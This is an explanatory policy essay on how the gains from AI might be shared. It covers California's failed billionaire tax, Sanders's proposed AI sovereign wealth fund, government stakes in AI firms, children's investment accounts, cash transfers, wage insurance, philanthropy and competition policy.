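In November 2026, California voters narrowly rejected what would have been the first state wealth tax in the country. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The health care workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion. The vote was 52.8% to 47.2% against, according to Hwang (2026), *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*.

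A one-time tax can't discourage saving if people are sure it won't be repeated, because it applies to wealth that already exists. But people may doubt that, and the union has said it will try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find money for health care. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave the state, which would then lose their income tax payments.

The billionaires spent less than 40 cents for every $100 the union hoped to collect. Their spending may not be why they won, because Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the measure.

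Voters also approved Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires paid for most of the $159 million campaign behind it. State lawmakers can't override the ban, so supporters of a wealth tax would have to win another statewide vote to remove it.

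Taxes on high incomes did much better. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Washington State voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million and that Colorado voters approved a rate of 8.4%. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also passed new taxes on people with incomes over $1 million.

But an income tax doesn't apply to unrealized gains, which account for most of what the boom has added to top fortunes. If a founder's shares rise from $10 billion to $20 billion and she sells none, a 9.9% income tax collects nothing on the gain. California's 5% wealth tax would have taken $1 billion.

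### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill in June 2026 that would put half of every large American AI company into a public wealth fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales to pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, halving each existing owner's stake. The bill covers data centers, AI chips and advanced robots as well as large models. Companies with other businesses, such as Amazon, would first have to split off their AI operations.

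Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also applies it to shares that a company issues later. For every new share the company sells to an investor or gives to an employee, the fund would also get one. Selling shares to raise money would therefore dilute existing owners about twice as much as it does now, which is a real cost for companies that need huge sums for data centers.

The fund would receive the same mix of share classes as existing owners, including shares with extra votes. A founder with 10% of the shares and 53% of the votes would be left with 5% of the shares and 26% of the votes. The fund would have half of the votes, enough to block decisions but not to pass them alone.

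A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders and could remove them only for cause. No more than four could come from one party. The fund's representatives on company boards could put worker welfare, safety or the environment ahead of profit.

Critics object to this concentration of power. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes the reach of the commission's influence. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues that representatives with the same goals on every board could end up coordinating companies that should compete. The bill forbids such coordination, but the think tank doubts anyone could enforce the ban. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square expected AI companies to move abroad.

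The bill had little chance under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but to enact it they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) adds that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

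### What would each person get?

A $7 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would distribute $280 billion, or about $820 for each of roughly 342 million US residents. The bill would allow 5%, which explains why Sanders promises more than $1,000.

| Value of the fund | Yearly payout at 4% | Per resident at 4% | Per resident at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 trillion (valuations halve) | $140 billion | $410 | $510 |
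| $7 trillion | $280 billion | $820 | $1,020 |
| $70 trillion (valuations grow tenfold) | $2.8 trillion | $8,190 | $10,230 |

At today's valuations, a 4% annual payout from the fund would give a family of four about $3,300, which is useful but far too little to replace wages. If valuations rose tenfold, the family would get nearly $33,000 a year. The AI companies would then be worth $140 trillion, three-quarters of what all American households own now, so the fund would pay a living income only if AI had already transformed the economy.

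The source of the cash is also unclear. If Nvidia paid out all its profit at the latest quarter's rate, the fund's half would be about $130 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI reported operating losses in their latest figures. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. Congress might have to borrow the rest, or the commission could press companies to pay dividends instead of building data centers.

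Sanders justifies the fund by arguing that AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity. The bill would pay only Americans, although people all over the world wrote the text and code used to train the models.

### Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway, which both turned oil money into lasting public wealth. Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue since 1976. Patrick Schena's Fortune article *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) puts the state's fund at $91 billion. That is about $123,000 per resident, six times the $20,500 that Sanders's fund would hold for each American.

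Alaska's checks to residents were $3,284 each in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund that pays for them also helps pay for the state government, so legislators have to choose each year between bigger checks and public services.

Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion or more than $350,000 per resident, supports the national budget and doesn't pay residents directly. The government's rule is that it should spend about 3% of the fund a year on average, roughly what the investments can earn after inflation.

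Both funds invest in thousands of companies around the world, and Norway's invests only abroad, so that the country's investments don't depend on oil as its income does. Sanders's fund would start with only AI shares. If the boom ended in a crash, the payments would shrink just as a recession was putting people out of work.

There is still a case for holding AI shares as insurance. If AI took people's jobs and made its owners rich, the shares would pay most when workers most needed the money.

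Norway's sovereign wealth fund mostly holds small stakes in companies, so it has little power over any one of them. A similar fund could suit anyone who mainly wants to share the money from AI, but it wouldn't give the public a say over the technology, which is one of Sanders's two aims.

### Smaller stakes, and who proposes them

The Trump administration prefers voluntary deals. It has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, partly by converting government loans and grants into shares, according to the American Action Forum. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) lists Intel and IBM among these companies, but reports that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public a share of the AI companies. The Congressional Research Service found no public details of a plan as of July.

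Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to the public, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. At spring 2026 valuations, 5% stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would together be worth about $88 billion. Paying out 4% of that would give each American about $10 a year.

A government that owns part of a company profits when the company grows. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and points out that owning it gives officials a reason to help the company grow. The same officials may have to decide whether the company's next model is too dangerous to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman might also be hoping for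 goodwill or government contracts.

OpenAI's policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), raises the same conflict of interest. It presents its ideas as a starting point for debate and offers research grants to people who develop them. The proposals include a public wealth fund and, according to The Decoder, higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) interprets the paper as marketing from a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

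The proposals aren't wrong just because a company made them, and some would cost OpenAI's shareholders money. But a company can gain a reputation for generosity by proposing a tax that Congress may never pass. It can also discuss sharing its profits without addressing whether competitors or regulators should reduce them. A commitment to give away a stated percentage of shares by a stated date would be much better evidence of its intentions.

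### Do Americans want this?

In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, and 69% were in favor (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points.

Wording matters more. People who hear that companies will hand over shares may think only of the benefit, and may answer differently if they hear that a retirement account might lose value. Californians heard months of such arguments before they voted on the billionaire tax. Most Americans probably like the idea, but that doesn't show it would survive a campaign costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

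In July, about 200 economists and computer scientists, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned in a letter that AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" as well as major gains in living standards. They called for AI that complements people. Schena's article discusses the letter alongside the Sanders bill, but warning about job losses doesn't mean the signers support a wealth fund.

### Accounts for children

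Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers "pre-distribution" to cash, according to Tom's Hardware. Pre-distribution means giving people assets early so that they share in later growth. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* mentions the idea of putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

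The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. At a return of 5% after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by the child's 18th birthday. If the parents added the maximum every year, the account would hold about $143,000. The accounts give every child some capital, but they could widen the gap between children whose parents can save and those whose parents can't.

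Giving all of Altman's 5% to children would add about $1,200 per child. Larger public deposits for poorer children would do more to narrow the gap. But the accounts would not help a 50-year-old who lost her job next year.

### Cash and help for displaced workers

Cash is the most direct way to help people who have neither wages nor capital. Paying every US resident $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year, about an eighth of national income. Funding this entirely from capital income, which is 40% of national income, would take 31% of capital income on top of existing taxes. If AI doubled national income and capital's share rose to 80%, the same payments would take only 8% of capital income.

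Two US studies found that cash payments had only small effects on work, despite the objection that free money makes recipients stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's checks didn't reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. In a larger experiment that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois got $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group that got $50 a month. Such effects would hardly matter in an economy that no longer needed people's work, but neither study can show how people live on these payments when there are few jobs to go back to.

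In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would start with measures that keep people in work. These include tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the loss when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If an accountant went from a $60,000 job to one paying $44,000, insurance that covered half of the difference would pay her $8,000 a year. Amodei would turn to a basic income only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, and he suggests funding it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

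Wage insurance has a good record on a small scale. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American program for older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Those who qualified for wage insurance were more likely to find work, and the program roughly paid for itself. But wage insurance only helps if other jobs exist, so it suits a slow transition much better than full automation. Incentives to avoid layoffs are harder to defend, since the government would also pay for many jobs that employers would have kept anyway.

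### Would help come in time?

Workers could lose a lot before AI created much new wealth to share. In the earlier example with ten tasks, the average worker at first loses $7.50 to the new machine, and machine owners gain $12.50. A government would have to take 60% of the owners' gain to make up the workers' loss. If the machine were only 5% cheaper than people, the government would have to take 95%.

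Universal payments are a poor remedy at that stage. Suppose AI displaced 5 million workers who had earned $50,000 each, or $250 billion in total. The $280 billion from Sanders's fund would more than cover the loss if it went only to them. If it were divided among all residents, each displaced worker would get $820.

The Congressional Research Service reported no evidence of large-scale job losses from AI as of July 2026, so Congress still has time to prepare. OpenAI's paper proposes safety nets that start automatically. For example, unemployment benefits could become larger and last longer whenever the unemployment rate rose by a set amount. This wouldn't require anyone to prove that AI had caused the losses, which researchers have found very hard to do. But the extra benefits could miss beginners who never get hired, because people usually need a work history to qualify.

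Waiting to spread ownership carries a different risk. If Drago and Laine are right about the intelligence curse, people have the most power to demand a share while the economy still needs their work.

### Giving it away

Some of the new wealth may reach other people without any law requiring it. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a gift that would be worth $72 billion at the May valuation of $900 billion. That is about an eighth of the roughly $590 billion Americans gave to charity in 2024. Divided equally among US residents, it would be a single payment of about $210 each, and the founders might not choose to give it to Americans.

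Donors decide where and when their money goes, so philanthropy could help people in poor countries, whom American taxes or wealth funds are unlikely to help. But a public pledge usually isn't legally binding. Hundreds of very rich people have promised to give away at least half of their wealth under the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, found in 2025 that the original American signers who were still billionaires had together become much richer since 2010. They may still keep their promise, because the pledge allows them to give the money in their wills.

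### Making AI companies compete

Competition policy could spread the gains without the government collecting any money, because sellers with strong rivals pass more of their cost savings on to users. Regulators could block mergers, stop cloud companies from favoring the developers they partly own, and make it easier for customers to switch models. They would want to examine deals like Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, where developers share free models.

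Lower prices would still do little for people with no income, and competition could push developers to release models before testing them properly.

Strong competition would also leave less profit for a public fund to collect. If rivals drove AI prices down to cost, a half stake in every AI company might be worth far less than $7 trillion, but the public would already have much of the gain as customers. If one company pulled far ahead, prices could stay high and a public stake in it would be very valuable. A government that doesn't know which will happen has a reason to pursue both competition and a public fund. But once it depended on the fund's income, it might be less willing to let new competitors reduce that income.
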